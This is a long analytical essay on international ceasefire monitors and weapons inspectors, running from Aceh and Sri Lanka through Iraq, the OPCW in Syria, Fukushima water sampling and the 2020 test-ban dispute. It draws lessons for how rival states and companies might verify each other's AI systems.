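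The monitors don't deserve all the credit for this, because an earlier ceasefire in Aceh failed even though it also had monitors. Under that ceasefire, signed in December 2002, 50 foreign monitors worked in joint teams with 50 people from each side. In March 2003 a crowd wrecked their office in the town of Takengon, and in May the government declared martial law and sent the army back. Those monitors had weaker powers than their successors, but the larger difference was that in 2002 the two sides still disagreed about whether Aceh should be independent, and each was using the ceasefire to strengthen its position.

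### Sri Lanka, 2002–08

In February 2002, the Sri Lankan government and the Tamil Tigers, who wanted a separate state in the north and east, signed a ceasefire that Norway had brokered. The agreement let Norway appoint the head of the monitoring mission, who had the final say on what the text meant. All the monitors came from the Nordic countries.

The agreement promised the monitors immediate access to any place where one side alleged a violation. On land this worked tolerably for the first few years. Monitoring at sea was dangerous because monitors travelled on naval vessels that the Tigers regarded as targets. In May 2006 the Tigers attacked a convoy that included a troop ship with a monitor aboard.

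Unlike most missions, this one ruled on complaints and published a running count of violations. By the end of April 2007 it had found 3,830 by the Tigers and 351 by the government. Child recruitment was the largest category. Sinhalese nationalists had long accused the Norwegians of favouring the Tigers, so a count of eleven to one against the Tigers should have been unusually persuasive. The government often quoted the count.

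The Sri Lankan government respected the mission but rejected findings against itself. In August 2006 gunmen killed 17 local staff of the charity Action Against Hunger in the town of Muttur. The mission concluded that government forces were responsible, and the government dismissed the finding as biased.

By then the mission was falling apart because the European Union had put the Tigers on its list of terrorist organisations on 29 May 2006, a decision unrelated to the mission's findings. The Tigers declared that they could no longer guarantee the safety of monitors from Sweden, Denmark and Finland, which are EU members, or regard them as neutral. About two-thirds of the staff, including the Swedish general who led the mission, had to leave by 1 September. The remaining Norwegians and Icelanders were too few to cover a war that had already resumed in all but name.

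The monitors had to leave because their own governments had taken a side on another matter on 29 May. They were as fair as before, and nobody had caught them favouring the government. An American or Chinese AI evaluator would face the same risk from the next round of sanctions or chip controls, however scrupulous she was.

The government gave notice in January 2008 that it was leaving the ceasefire, as the agreement allowed, and the mission closed two weeks later. The army defeated the Tigers in May 2009. Full-scale war has not resumed, which fits Fortna's finding that peace usually lasts longer after an outright victory. The monitors did not contribute to this peace.

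### Syria, 2012

The UN Supervision Mission in Syria lasted four months. Kofi Annan, the former UN secretary-general, had persuaded President Bashar al-Assad's government and its armed opponents to accept a ceasefire in April 2012, and the Security Council created the mission on 21 April. By the end of June it had 280 unarmed military observers and about 120 civilian staff.

The government's consent was limited, and observers had to pass its checkpoints to travel. After reports of a massacre at the hamlet of al-Qubeir in early June, soldiers turned the observers back and someone shot at their vehicles. The observers did not reach the hamlet until two days after the killings.

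The observers had more success at Houla, where 108 people, nearly half of them children, died on 25 May. They arrived the next day, counted bodies and found marks and fragments of tank shells. The opposition had few if any tanks there. The Security Council, including Assad's ally Russia, then condemned government artillery and tank fire on a residential area. The observers could not show who had killed the other victims at close range, and the Council did not blame anyone for those deaths. The Syrian government denied responsibility for any of the killings.

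So the finding convinced an audience that had reasons to resist it, on the part of the question for which the observers had physical evidence. But it did not change how the Syrian army behaved. On 16 June the mission's commander, the Norwegian general Robert Mood, suspended patrols because the violence had become too dangerous. In July the Council extended the mission for a final 30 days and said it would consider a further extension only if the use of heavy weapons stopped and violence dropped enough for the observers to work. Neither happened, and the mission ended in August.

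Those conditions made sense for the safety of unarmed people, but they meant that monitors could stay in Syria only if the country needed them less. PeaceRep's *Ceasefire monitoring* (2021) calls it a paradox that monitoring is often most needed where it is least able to work. It also argues that without real commitment from the parties, monitoring is unlikely to be effective and may make things worse. No later Syrian ceasefire did better for long. Clayton, Mason and colleagues compared nine peace processes in *Ceasefires* (2025) and found that every strategy tried in Syria had failed to stop the war by the time they wrote.

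### Ukraine, 2014–22

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a regional security body that includes both Russia and Ukraine, sent civilian monitors to Ukraine in March 2014. The OSCE decides by consensus, so Russia had to approve the mission and each renewal. From September 2014 the monitors' main job was to watch the front line in the east, where Ukrainian troops faced separatists whom Russia armed and supported.

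The OSCE monitors in Ukraine had cameras, drones, hundreds of staff and a larger budget than most missions. They published a report almost every day. They mostly counted explosions and bursts of fire, recording about 400,000 in 2017. Both sides blocked their patrols, the separatists much more often, and people on the ground jammed or shot at the drones. Verjee notes that aerial surveillance gave the parties new reasons to behave but also new things to resist.

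The mission did not say who had violated the ceasefire, though careful readers could sometimes work it out when a report said where shells had landed and which direction they had come from. The Loop's *How to monitor a new ceasefire in Ukraine* considers the lack of attribution a fundamental weakness, and blames it partly on a mandate that was too weak and partly on the need for Russia's continued approval. Because the reports did not name culprits, other governments found it harder to punish anyone and easier to respond selectively.

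The monitors' reticence at least kept the mission going for eight years. Russia might have allowed a bolder mission only one or two years, and it is hard to say what that mission would have achieved. Ukrainians, Russians and Western governments could all cite the same reports, because the monitors left them to decide for themselves who was to blame. The monitors did not always agree about what their mandate meant, according to Verjee, who thinks this made the mission less coherent.

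After Russia invaded in February 2022, the OSCE evacuated its international staff and switched off the remote cameras two days into the war. The cameras would probably have failed within days anyway, but some people who know the mission regret losing evidence of how the invasion began. Russia then refused to renew the mandate, which expired on 31 March. Russian-backed authorities arrested several of the mission's Ukrainian employees, and a court in Luhansk sentenced two of them to 13 years in prison.

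The mission's years of data were of limited use for early warning. Its monitors saw violence increase in the days before the invasion, but satellite pictures and American intelligence had already shown troops gathering on the Russian side of the border, where the monitors had no right to look.

### Thailand and Cambodia, 2025–26

Thailand and Cambodia fought over their border in July 2025, agreed a ceasefire, and fought again in December. More than 100 soldiers and civilians died. A second ceasefire took effect on 27 December. Observers from other members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) were supposed to help both ceasefires hold.

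The observers are in effect two teams, one on each side of the Thai-Cambodian border, and each depends on its host. On 25 June 2026 the Thai army took a 13-member team, which included Thai representatives, around Si Sa Ket province and briefed it on Cambodian rockets and landmines. Cambodia showed its team a damaged temple that it blamed on Thai forces. *Asean monitors* (Beltran, 2026) reports analysts' fears that observers without enforcement power will end up validating each side's propaganda.

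Reports from the two countries give those analysts some support. The Nation's *Thailand opens border area to ASEAN observers near Preah Vihear* (2026) reported that the observers had acknowledged Thailand's efforts to protect civilians, and that letting them in reflected the country's transparency. Two months later, the Cambodian state news agency headlined its account of another visit *ASEAN Observer Team Inspects Unlawful Thai Military Positions in Oddar Meanchey Province*. The observers did see shipping containers, barbed wire and trenches there, but the word "unlawful" came from Cambodia's defence ministry. Whether the positions were unlawful depends on where the border runs, which is what the two countries are fighting over.

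The landmine dispute is the hardest test of the observers' second task, telling accidents from attacks. In November 2025 a mine injured Thai soldiers on patrol, and Thailand suspended the peace terms. The Thai government said Cambodian troops had laid fresh mines. Cambodia denied it and pointed out that decades of war had left the border full of old ones. The second round of fighting began within a month.

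Thai mine clearers working near one village in Sa Kaeo province had found 60 explosive devices by late March 2026, 51 of them Soviet-designed PMN mines, according to The Nation's *Mine clearance stepped up on Sa Kaeo border* (2026). With so many mines in the ground, an explosion is little evidence of when someone laid the mine. In February another mine critically injured a Thai soldier in Surin province. According to The Nation's *Thai Army warns of deep-strike retaliation if Cambodia fires PHL-03 at Thailand* (2026), the army's spokesman said that wood, leaves and soil had built up over the spot for a long time and that the mine may have lain deep. He also said that Cambodian troops may have planted it before they withdrew, to hurt Thai soldiers. Both could be true, and an observer who arrives after the explosion can't easily check either explanation.

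She could have learned more if she had surveyed the path a week earlier, because a mine found in ground that was recently clear must be new. ASEAN's observers mostly visit sites after an incident, with an escort who has already decided what happened. Cambodia has meanwhile made its own case. In August its mine-clearance agency briefed the observers on explosives that it says Thailand left behind (Agence Kampuchea Presse, *CMAC Briefs Military Attachés, ASEAN Observers on War Remnants*, 2026).

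The mission is still under way. Its latest reported visit was on 7 October 2026, to a checkpoint in Preah Vihear province. Cambodia said that Thai fortifications there were keeping 1,114 civilians from their homes, according to Agence Kampuchea Presse's *AOT-KH Visits An Ses Border Area to Observe Post-Ceasefire Situation* (2026). By then the ceasefire had lasted more than nine months, while the previous one had lasted barely four. Both the observers and exhaustion may have helped it last, but the public evidence isn't enough to separate their effects.

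### When monitors were believed, and when it mattered

| Mission | Had the parties settled their dispute? | Did it name violators? | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aceh | Yes | Seldom in public; it ruled on disputes with both sides in the room | It left after the main tasks and an election |
| Sri Lanka | No | Yes, with a public score | The government left the ceasefire |
| Syria | No | In part, after Houla | Violence stopped the patrols and the Council closed the mission |
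| Ukraine | No | No | Russia invaded and refused to renew it |
| Thailand–Cambodia | No | The public accounts come mainly from the two governments | Still at work in October 2026 |

Missions gained more credibility from physical evidence that others could examine than from anything about the monitors themselves. GAM's guns lay on a table in front of Indonesian officers, and the tank shells at Houla had left holes in the houses. The Nordic monitors in Sri Lanka came from small, distant countries with no stake in the island and were about as impartial as any group could be, but that did not protect them. The amount of data did not matter much either, since displaying GAM's 840 rifles settled more arguments than another mission's record of 400,000 explosions in a year.

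Naming violators had a more mixed record. Sri Lanka's mission attributed thousands of violations and lasted nearly six years, so a monitor does not always have to choose between attributing violations and surviving, as Ukraine might suggest. Its rulings annoyed both parties, but neither ended the mission over them. The Tigers expelled monitors because of an EU decision, and the government ended the ceasefire when it thought it could win the war. But attribution did not deter violations in Sri Lanka. The Tigers kept recruiting children while the mission counted them, probably because few of the people whose opinion they cared about were following the counts.

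No monitor in these five cases kept the peace against the will of a party that had decided to fight. Aceh comes closest to a controlled comparison, since the same two enemies had foreign monitors twice, and the monitoring worked only after they had settled the dispute behind the war. The comparison is far from clean, because the second mission also followed the tsunami and a change of president, and had a stronger mandate. These cases are compatible with Fortna's numbers, since observers could lower the risk of war a good deal among parties who are undecided or afraid of each other, and still do nothing about those who want to attack. PeaceRep concludes that monitoring is better at building confidence and keeping channels of communication open than at policing violations.

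Rivals in AI are in some ways closer to the parties in Sri Lanka than to those in Aceh, because the United States and China have not settled what they are competing for, and neither have the companies. Both sides of an unsettled dispute can still want a monitor who tells accidents from attacks. The landmine cases suggest that the monitor would need to have examined the AI system before the accident. If she arrives afterwards, escorted by the company or government that built it, she will have trouble telling how long a fault has been there, just as ceasefire monitors had trouble telling how old a mine was.

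The parties' treatment of the monitors was also informative, sometimes more than the monitors' reports. Soldiers who turn observers away from a massacre suggest by doing so that they have something to hide. A developer that cancels an evaluator's access in the middle of a test would likewise give its rivals a reason to worry. That wouldn't prove a violation, since the Tigers sent the Swedes and Danes home over a legal decision, not to hide a violation, and a company can always cite a deadline.

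## What happens when a party rejects an inspector's findings?

Ceasefire monitors were most convincing when they had physical evidence, which technical inspectors usually have. They collect soil, blood, seawater or seismic recordings that a good laboratory can examine without having seen the event. Governments have still rejected or overridden inspectors' findings on Iraq's weapons, chemical attacks in Syria and the water from Fukushima. A dispute about a possible Chinese nuclear test went differently because the monitor left the verdict to governments.

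### Iraq: correct and overruled

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to see that it did. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, took on Iraq's nuclear programme. The Council kept trade sanctions in place to make Iraq comply, but the inspectors had no enforcement power of their own. UNSCOM couldn't force its way into a site, and it had no say in what governments did with its reports.

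UNSCOM had no intelligence service either. Iraq hid a great deal in the early years and did not admit to making biological weapons until 1995, so UNSCOM borrowed experts from governments and a U-2 spy plane from the United States. It also began to listen in on the Iraqi units that moved documents and equipment out of the inspectors' way. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's access to Iraq for its own purposes. According to The Washington Post, American agents had worked under cover on UNSCOM's technical teams and hidden equipment in its remote monitoring system to eavesdrop on the Iraqi army, without UNSCOM's knowledge.

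By then UNSCOM had left Iraq. Its chairman, Richard Butler, reported on 15 December 1998 that Iraq was not cooperating. The inspectors flew out the next day, and American and British forces bombed the country for four days. Their targets included the security services that protected Saddam Hussein. Iraq had complained for years that the inspectors were spies, and its case was now stronger than most outsiders had supposed.

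The spying damaged inspectors' access to Iraq, though nobody showed that it had distorted any finding about weapons. UNSCOM never went back, and for almost four years no UN inspector searched Iraq for hidden weapons. Western intelligence agencies relied instead on old data and defectors' stories.

The Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body, UNMOVIC, under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix. The UN employed the inspectors itself instead of borrowing them from governments, and Blix accepted intelligence from governments but gave none back. The inspectors returned in November 2002 with the right to immediate access to any site, and American troops gathering in the Gulf put pressure on Iraq to honour it. By the time the inspectors left in March 2003, they had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites.

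The inspectors found a few empty chemical warheads and a type of missile that flew further than the rules allowed, and Iraq began destroying those missiles under their supervision. They found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons, but Blix did not clear Iraq. In January he told the Council that Iraq did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament. In February he said that Iraq had not accounted for about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent, but added, "One must not jump to the conclusion that they exist." On 7 March he asked for more time and said the work would take months.

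Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, was much more definite that day, reporting that his inspectors had found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The aluminium tubes that Washington had presented as parts for uranium centrifuges were probably for rockets. Letters that supposedly showed Iraq buying uranium from Niger were forgeries, and one carried the signature of a minister who had left office years before its date.

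Nine days later US Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei "frankly is wrong", and the invasion began within the week. Cheney argued, correctly, that the IAEA had underestimated Hussein before. It had missed most of Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991. The lake example shows how a monitor's bad record and a listener's strong suspicion can weaken the effect of a clean report. A clean report from an honest monitor who catches 80% of violations lowers a 90% belief in cheating only to 67%. If the listener thinks she catches only half of them, the belief falls only to 83%.

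Honest doubt doesn't fully explain the decision. The administration held that Iraq had to prove it had disarmed, and treated every gap in the paperwork as evidence that it had not. Removing Hussein had also been official American policy since 1998, and no finding about weapons could have achieved that.

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, with more than a thousand people, could search the whole country. Its first leader, David Kay, told the Senate in January 2004 that "we were almost all wrong". The group's final report that autumn, by Charles Duelfer, a former deputy head of UNSCOM, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stocks and abandoned its nuclear programme in 1991, and had no stockpiles in 2003. Hussein had hoped to start again once sanctions ended, so the suspicion about his intentions was reasonable. But Iraq had destroyed much of its stock in secret, without UN witnesses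 and with poor records, so it could not prove that the stock was gone.

### Syria: who may say who did it

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the treaty that bans these weapons. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Reports of new attacks soon followed. From 2014 an OPCW fact-finding mission investigated them, but it could determine only whether someone had used chemical weapons, not who. It also had no power to enter an area without the consent of whoever controlled it, or to punish anyone.

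The OPCW designed its laboratory procedure for disputed results. Inspectors seal each sample, and the inspected state may keep a portion. At least two laboratories in different places then analyse the rest without seeing each other's work, so that each can check the others. This is called a split sample. The OPCW uses only designated laboratories, which must keep passing its proficiency tests. In each test, laboratories have 15 days to identify chemicals that another laboratory has hidden in the material they receive. A laboratory fails if it reports a chemical that isn't there. The OPCW sends out real samples alongside clean and deliberately contaminated ones, all under code numbers, so the analysts don't know which are real.

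Several countries that disagree about Syria, including the United States, Russia and China, have had laboratories on the list. But the OPCW does not publish which laboratories handled a given sample, so outsiders can't tell whether a sceptical country's laboratory took part.

On 4 April 2017, sarin killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun, a rebel-held town. The inspectors couldn't safely go there, and most of their early samples came from victims and people on the rebel side. But the Syrian government also delivered samples it had obtained from the town, and those contained sarin too. The government could hardly accuse its enemies of contaminating them. Syria and Russia then argued mainly about who had released the gas.

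A separate body, the Joint Investigative Mechanism of the UN and the OPCW, had the job of identifying who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The Security Council had created it in 2015, with Russia's vote. The mechanism had already blamed Syrian forces for several chlorine attacks and Islamic State for one with mustard gas. In October 2017 it reported that it was confident Syria was responsible for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun. Impurities in the sarin matched the precursor chemical that Syria had surrendered three years earlier.

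Russia objected that the investigators had not visited the town and that nobody could verify how the samples were handled before the inspectors received them. These were real weaknesses, and the investigators had themselves reported that hospitals recorded some patients as arriving before the attack, which could mean poor record-keeping or staging. But Russia did not ask for a better investigation with the same powers. It had vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate two days before the report came out, and it vetoed two more attempts in November, so the body ceased to exist.

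Britain and its allies then took the question to the OPCW's full membership, where nobody has a veto. In June 2018 the members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation's staff identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. The team set up to do this blamed the Syrian air force for attacks in 2017 and 2018. In April 2021 the members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights. That was about the heaviest penalty the OPCW had, and Syria continued to deny the accusations.

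The attack on Douma, Syria, tested the OPCW's credibility from within. On 7 April 2018, when the government was about to retake the town, dozens of people died in an apartment block there. A yellow gas cylinder lay on the roof and another on a bed in a nearby building. A week later, before inspectors had reached the site, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian targets. The inspectors arrived two weeks after the deaths and never examined the bodies. In March 2019 they reported reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used.

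Two inspectors disagreed, and their objections leaked. Ian Henderson, an engineer, had studied the holes and dents and thought it more likely that somebody had placed the cylinders by hand than that an aircraft had dropped them. A second inspector complained that managers had rewritten an early draft and exaggerated the importance of faint traces of chlorinated chemicals. He also said that toxicologists had doubted whether chlorine could have caused the victims' symptoms. If the two men were right, three governments had bombed Syria in response to a staged scene.

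The OPCW's first reply focused on the inspectors themselves. In February 2020 its director-general, Fernando Arias, released an inquiry into the leaks. He said that Henderson had not been a member of the fact-finding mission, that the other inspector had left in August 2018, before most of the analysis, and that no evidence supported their views. Their limited involvement explained why they might have missed something, but not whether they had the physics wrong.

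The organisation responded better when it repeated the work. Before the 2019 report, three engineers in different countries had each calculated that the damage was consistent with cylinders falling from a height. The team that assigned responsibility later reconsidered the theory that the attack was staged, along with the others, using 70 samples and 66 witness statements. It consulted new specialists, who found that a high concentration of chlorine could have killed people that fast. In January 2023 it concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders and that 43 people it could name had died.

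Most people who read both sides should find the 2023 conclusion much more likely than a staged scene. But the OPCW published only summaries of its engineering studies, which didn't give a sceptic enough detail to rerun them. Split samples could show what was in a piece of wood from the apartment but not how a gas cylinder had come through the ceiling, so on that question the reader had to trust the OPCW's choice of experts.

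After Assad fell in December 2024, medics who had publicly denied the Douma attack told the news agency AFP that officials had pressured them into it. The new government let the inspectors back in, and the OPCW said there might be more than 100 sites to examine, far more than Assad had declared.

### Fukushima: the accuser's own laboratory

A tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan in 2011, and the water its operator, TEPCO, used to cool the melted fuel became radioactive. TEPCO filters the water but can't remove tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. Japan decided to dilute the water and release it into the Pacific over several decades, and asked the IAEA to review the plan.

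The IAEA says its review of the Fukushima water discharge took nearly two years and drew on outside experts from eleven countries. Its July 2023 report concluded that the discharge would have "a negligible radiological impact on people and the environment". The IAEA had no authority to license or forbid the discharge, or to control any country's seafood imports.

China rejected the report the same day. Deng Ge of the China Atomic Energy Authority complained of "limitations and partiality" and said the final text did not fully reflect the views of the experts the IAEA had consulted, according to China Daily's *China lodges concerns with IAEA approval of nuclear water discharge*. China banned all Japanese seafood when the discharge began on 24 August 2023. It had been buying more than a fifth of Japan's seafood exports, according to The Jakarta Post's *China to suspend imports of Japanese seafood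 amid diplomatic dispute* (2025).

Before September 2024, Beijing had to trust the IAEA, which Japan had invited and which relied partly on TEPCO's data. That month Japan and the IAEA agreed on extra sampling that let other countries' laboratories take part, and China reached an understanding with Japan on the same terms. Specialists from several countries now visit the plant and the sea around it, watch or carry out the sampling, and take a share of the samples home to analyse. The IAEA's *Additional Measures for Independent Sampling and Analysis* includes checks on the diluted water as well as on seawater and fish after the discharge. Other missions collect water before dilution, so anyone trying to cheat would have to evade checks at several stages.

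Unlike an ordinary expert review, this arrangement has Chinese specialists present when the sample leaves the tank, so nobody can give them a cleaner one later. It also uses a Chinese laboratory, which had little reason to miss contamination that would have justified its government's ban. By Kydd's reasoning about friendly advisers, the laboratory's clean result should persuade Chinese officials more than one from the IAEA.

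The first such result came in April 2025, when China's foreign ministry announced that samples from February contained no abnormal levels of tritium, caesium or strontium, according to Pressian's *누가 바다의 방사능을 측정하는가* (2026), a Korean commentary on who should measure the sea. The ministry added that one clean survey could not guarantee future results, and China kept up its opposition to the discharge. The caveat is fair, because split samples can show that the laboratories measured correctly but not what TEPCO will release next year. Only repeated visits can address that, and there have been several.

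At the end of June 2025 China partly lifted the ban. Its customs authority said that long-term monitoring had "not shown abnormalities", Fortune (2025) reported. Fukushima and nine other prefectures stayed under the ban, and a first batch of scallops arrived in early November, according to Caixin Global's *China Halts Japanese Seafood Imports Amid Diplomatic Row* (2025).

The recovery lasted a couple of weeks. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that month that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could lead to a Japanese military response, and Beijing demanded a retraction. On 19 November Japanese media reported that China was halting seafood imports again. The official reason, according to The Jakarta Post, was a need for more monitoring of the water, but no new measurement had given Beijing cause for alarm.

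Chinese specialists continued to take samples after the new halt. They sampled diluted water within weeks, according to METI, Japan's economy ministry. *Additional Measures under the IAEA Framework* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that they collected seawater again in June 2026 while the IAEA's head looked on. Seafood exports to China were still at a standstill in August, and a Japanese official said the root cause was political, according to *日媒：高市涉台答辩令日水产品对华出口继续受阻* (2026), a report in Singapore's Lianhe Zaobao citing the Japanese news agency Kyodo. In November, Takaichi went to China for a summit of Pacific economies and left without formal talks with Xi, according to Japan Today's *Takaichi leaves China without summit with Xi on APEC sidelines*.

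On 28 October 2026 the IAEA published results for seawater and flounder from September 2025. Ten laboratories, from Japan, China, South Korea, New Zealand, Russia, Switzerland and the IAEA, had measured the same samples and nearly agreed, according to 日本時事新聞's *処理水放出後の海水と魚、6か国とIAEAの分析値がほぼ一致 ロシアの1機関はトリチウムで外れ値* (2026), a Japanese news report. One Russian laboratory's tritium figure was an outlier. If only two laboratories had taken part, nobody could have told from the results which was wrong. Because ten did, the most likely explanation is an error in one laboratory, and people can see this without knowing anything about Russian motives.

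The IAEA had also run separate proficiency comparisons for the marine laboratories, and in September 2026 the Japanese ones did well in the latest round, Pressian noted. These comparisons test whether laboratories can detect known amounts of radioactive material, which split samples of real seawater can't show. If the radioactivity in seawater is close to the limit of what instruments can detect, ten poor laboratories could all report "nothing found" and agree with each other.

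The scientific result did not settle the matter inside Japan either. Members of the national fishing federation had never agreed to the release, and tritium measurements could not substitute for their consent. The federation's head said in August 2026 that his members still opposed the discharge and had not recovered their lost markets, according to Xinhua's *Opposition remains on 3rd anniversary of Japan's ocean discharge of nuclear wastewater* (2026).

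### The test ban: a monitor that gives no verdict

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions. Its monitoring body in Vienna, the CTBTO, looks for them with seismic stations, underwater microphones, low-frequency sound detectors and air samplers. At the start of 2026 it had 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337.

Under the *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), the CTBTO must make all its data, raw and processed, available to every member state. Its analysts publish lists of events and screen out those that look natural or like mining blasts. But the treaty's protocol, as published on the U.S. Department of State's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* page, leaves the final judgement about any event to the states. A government that distrusts the CTBTO's filters can supply its own and have the data centre run them.

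This sharing of raw data addresses a different suspicion than a split sample does. A government that fears the monitor's analysts are biased can analyze the recordings itself, but it still depends on the sensors. The country that hosts a station owns and operates it, and in 2020 the US State Department accused China of frequently blocking data from its stations. Ford (2026), who helped write the accusation as a State Department official, quotes it in *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications*.

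On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had secretly carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had hidden the test by decoupling, which means setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. China called the charge "completely groundless" and a pretext for American tests (Liang 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*).

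The CTBTO (2026) replied the same day that its network had detected no event on that date consistent with a nuclear test, and that it could detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. The Loop's *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control* interpreted this as the monitor disputing the American claim. On 17 February a second US official said the event had a magnitude of 2.75 and that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded it. The CTBTO (2026) then confirmed two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at the time he gave, but they were far too small for it to determine their cause.

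The two answers are consistent, but the first was easy to misread. Finding nothing with a sensitive instrument is a reason to believe that nothing happened, whereas an instrument that can't detect anything below 500 tonnes gives almost no evidence about whether there was an explosion that would register as ten tonnes.

The United States estimated a yield of ten tonnes, assuming the explosion took place in solid rock without a cavity. Liang, citing a 2012 study by the US National Academies, reports that decoupling, or setting off the explosion in a cavity, can reduce the apparent yield in hard rock by a factor of 20 to 40, so a ten-tonne signal could come from a test of 200 to 400 tonnes. Rombach (2026), in *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, argues that so large a yield would point to a nuclear explosion, because permitted experiments with ordinary explosives are smaller. This reasoning is circular,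 because the larger figure already assumes that somebody set off a bomb in a cavity.

Rombach also reads the second signal as the cavity collapsing after the blast. The CTBTO's coordinates for the two events are nearly 60 kilometres apart, which is a long way for a collapsing cavity, but estimates from signals this faint could be off by tens of kilometres. Ben Dando, who heads verification at the Norwegian seismic institute NORSAR, told NPR (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026) that the mix of waves was consistent with an explosion, but that the signal was weak and came from a single station. He thought a natural event was still possible.

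Ford finds the American claim highly credible, mainly because officials said they knew of Chinese preparations, which they must have learned about through intelligence. He may be right, but nobody without a security clearance can check that intelligence. Ford has also argued for years that the United States should carry out small tests, so his endorsement fits a policy he already favored.

The treaty provides for inspections that could reveal more. Up to 40 inspectors could search as much as 1,000 square kilometres, and none of them could be a citizen of the accusing or the accused country. But inspections can begin only when the treaty enters into force, which requires ratification by the United States and China, among others, and neither has ratified it. The accuser and the accused are therefore both preventing inspections that might settle their dispute. Even if inspections began tomorrow,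 the most telling radioactive gases from 2020 would have decayed long ago.

China and Russia declined an American invitation to visit the Nevada test site, Rombach notes. In September 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that Washington had been holding quiet talks with Beijing about its arsenal, according to Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). At the end of that month the United States set off an underground chemical explosion to improve its detection of small nuclear blasts, The Straits Times reported in *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026).

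### What a rejection cost

The United States faced few consequences at the time for overriding the inspectors in March 2003. The Security Council would not authorise the war and several allies stayed out, but Blix and ElBaradei could only ask for more time. Russia faced even fewer consequences for ending the Syrian investigation, since it did not have to justify its veto. China's seafood ban hurt Japanese fishers, but Chinese buyers could get scallops elsewhere. In the dispute over June 2020, neither side had to reject a finding because the CTBTO had not reached one.

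Rejecting the findings became more awkward for a government that had handled the evidence itself. After Syria delivered samples containing sarin, it had to argue that someone else had released the gas. After a Chinese laboratory found the seawater normal, Beijing objected instead to what might happen in the future. It also cited its own laboratory's result to justify reopening the market in 2025, which would have been harder to do by citing the IAEA report it had spent two years attacking. A rival's own result can therefore let it change its position without conceding that the monitor was right.

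Even then, the consequences were modest. Syria lost its vote but kept its allies. China halted the imports again during a dispute over Taiwan and gave monitoring as the reason. Chinese specialists kept sampling through 2026, which suggests that Beijing still valued the measurements for its own information, despite its public statements about fish.

Voting rules also mattered, because Russia could block an investigator in the Security Council but had only one vote among many in the OPCW. In the Iraq and test-ban cases, the inspectors' supporters had no equivalent forum.

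### What it was worth to be right

The Iraq Survey Group vindicated the UN inspectors about a year and a half after the invasion. The IAEA and ElBaradei received the Nobel Peace Prize in 2005. UNMOVIC never returned to Iraq, and the Security Council closed it in 2007. The vindication came too late to prevent the war, in which well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians died.

The experience of Iraq changed how people heard the next accusation. In August 2013, when the British government wanted to join strikes on Syria over the sarin attack near Damascus, the House of Commons refused, and many speakers brought up Iraq. But the public mostly remembered that governments had been wrong about weapons of mass destruction and forgot that the inspectors had been right. People who believed the Douma attack was staged could present it as a repeat of Iraq, with the OPCW's inspectors in the role of the intelligence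 agencies.

The OPCW's years of unwelcome reports on Syria did little to restrain Assad, but they were useful to the people who replaced him. In 2018, the OPCW's members instructed it to preserve its evidence and share it with a UN body that prepares criminal cases. When the government changed, the inspectors had a list of places to look and a record to check new witnesses' accounts against.

The data from June 2020 may still yield an answer, because the CTBTO stores every raw recording as well as its own conclusions. Almost six years later, Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched that day's signals by comparing waveforms, a method that can detect events too faint for routine analysis. Such an archive would be harder to arrange for AI, where the raw material includes the developer's secrets. It can correct the record, but it can't help a government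 that has to decide this month whether its rival is cheating.

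## What must a mandate settle in advance?

A mandate is the agreed text that fixes what a monitor may examine, conclude and publish. For years, the OPCW's mandate let it investigate chemical attacks in Syria but not say who was responsible, and the test-ban treaty leaves the final judgment about a suspected nuclear explosion to governments. Rivals do best to settle the mandate before the first inspection, when neither side knows whom the findings will hurt.

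### Who sits on it and how they vote

Rivals who can't agree on one neutral person can each pick someone they trust. Three Cold War commissions in Asia tried this.

The Korean armistice of 1953 created a Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission to check that neither side brought in reinforcements or new types of weapon. GCSP (2026), a security-policy centre in Geneva, calls it "an independent and impartial body", which is an overstatement. The armistice counted a country as neutral if its combat troops had not fought in Korea. The American-led UN Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland, while North Korea and China nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. Each inspection team had equal numbers from the two pairs, and nobody could break a tie. When the pairs disagreed, the two armies got two incompatible accounts. The UN Command complained that the Poles and Czechoslovaks were blocking real inspection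 in the North, and in 1956 it stopped the teams from inspecting in the South.

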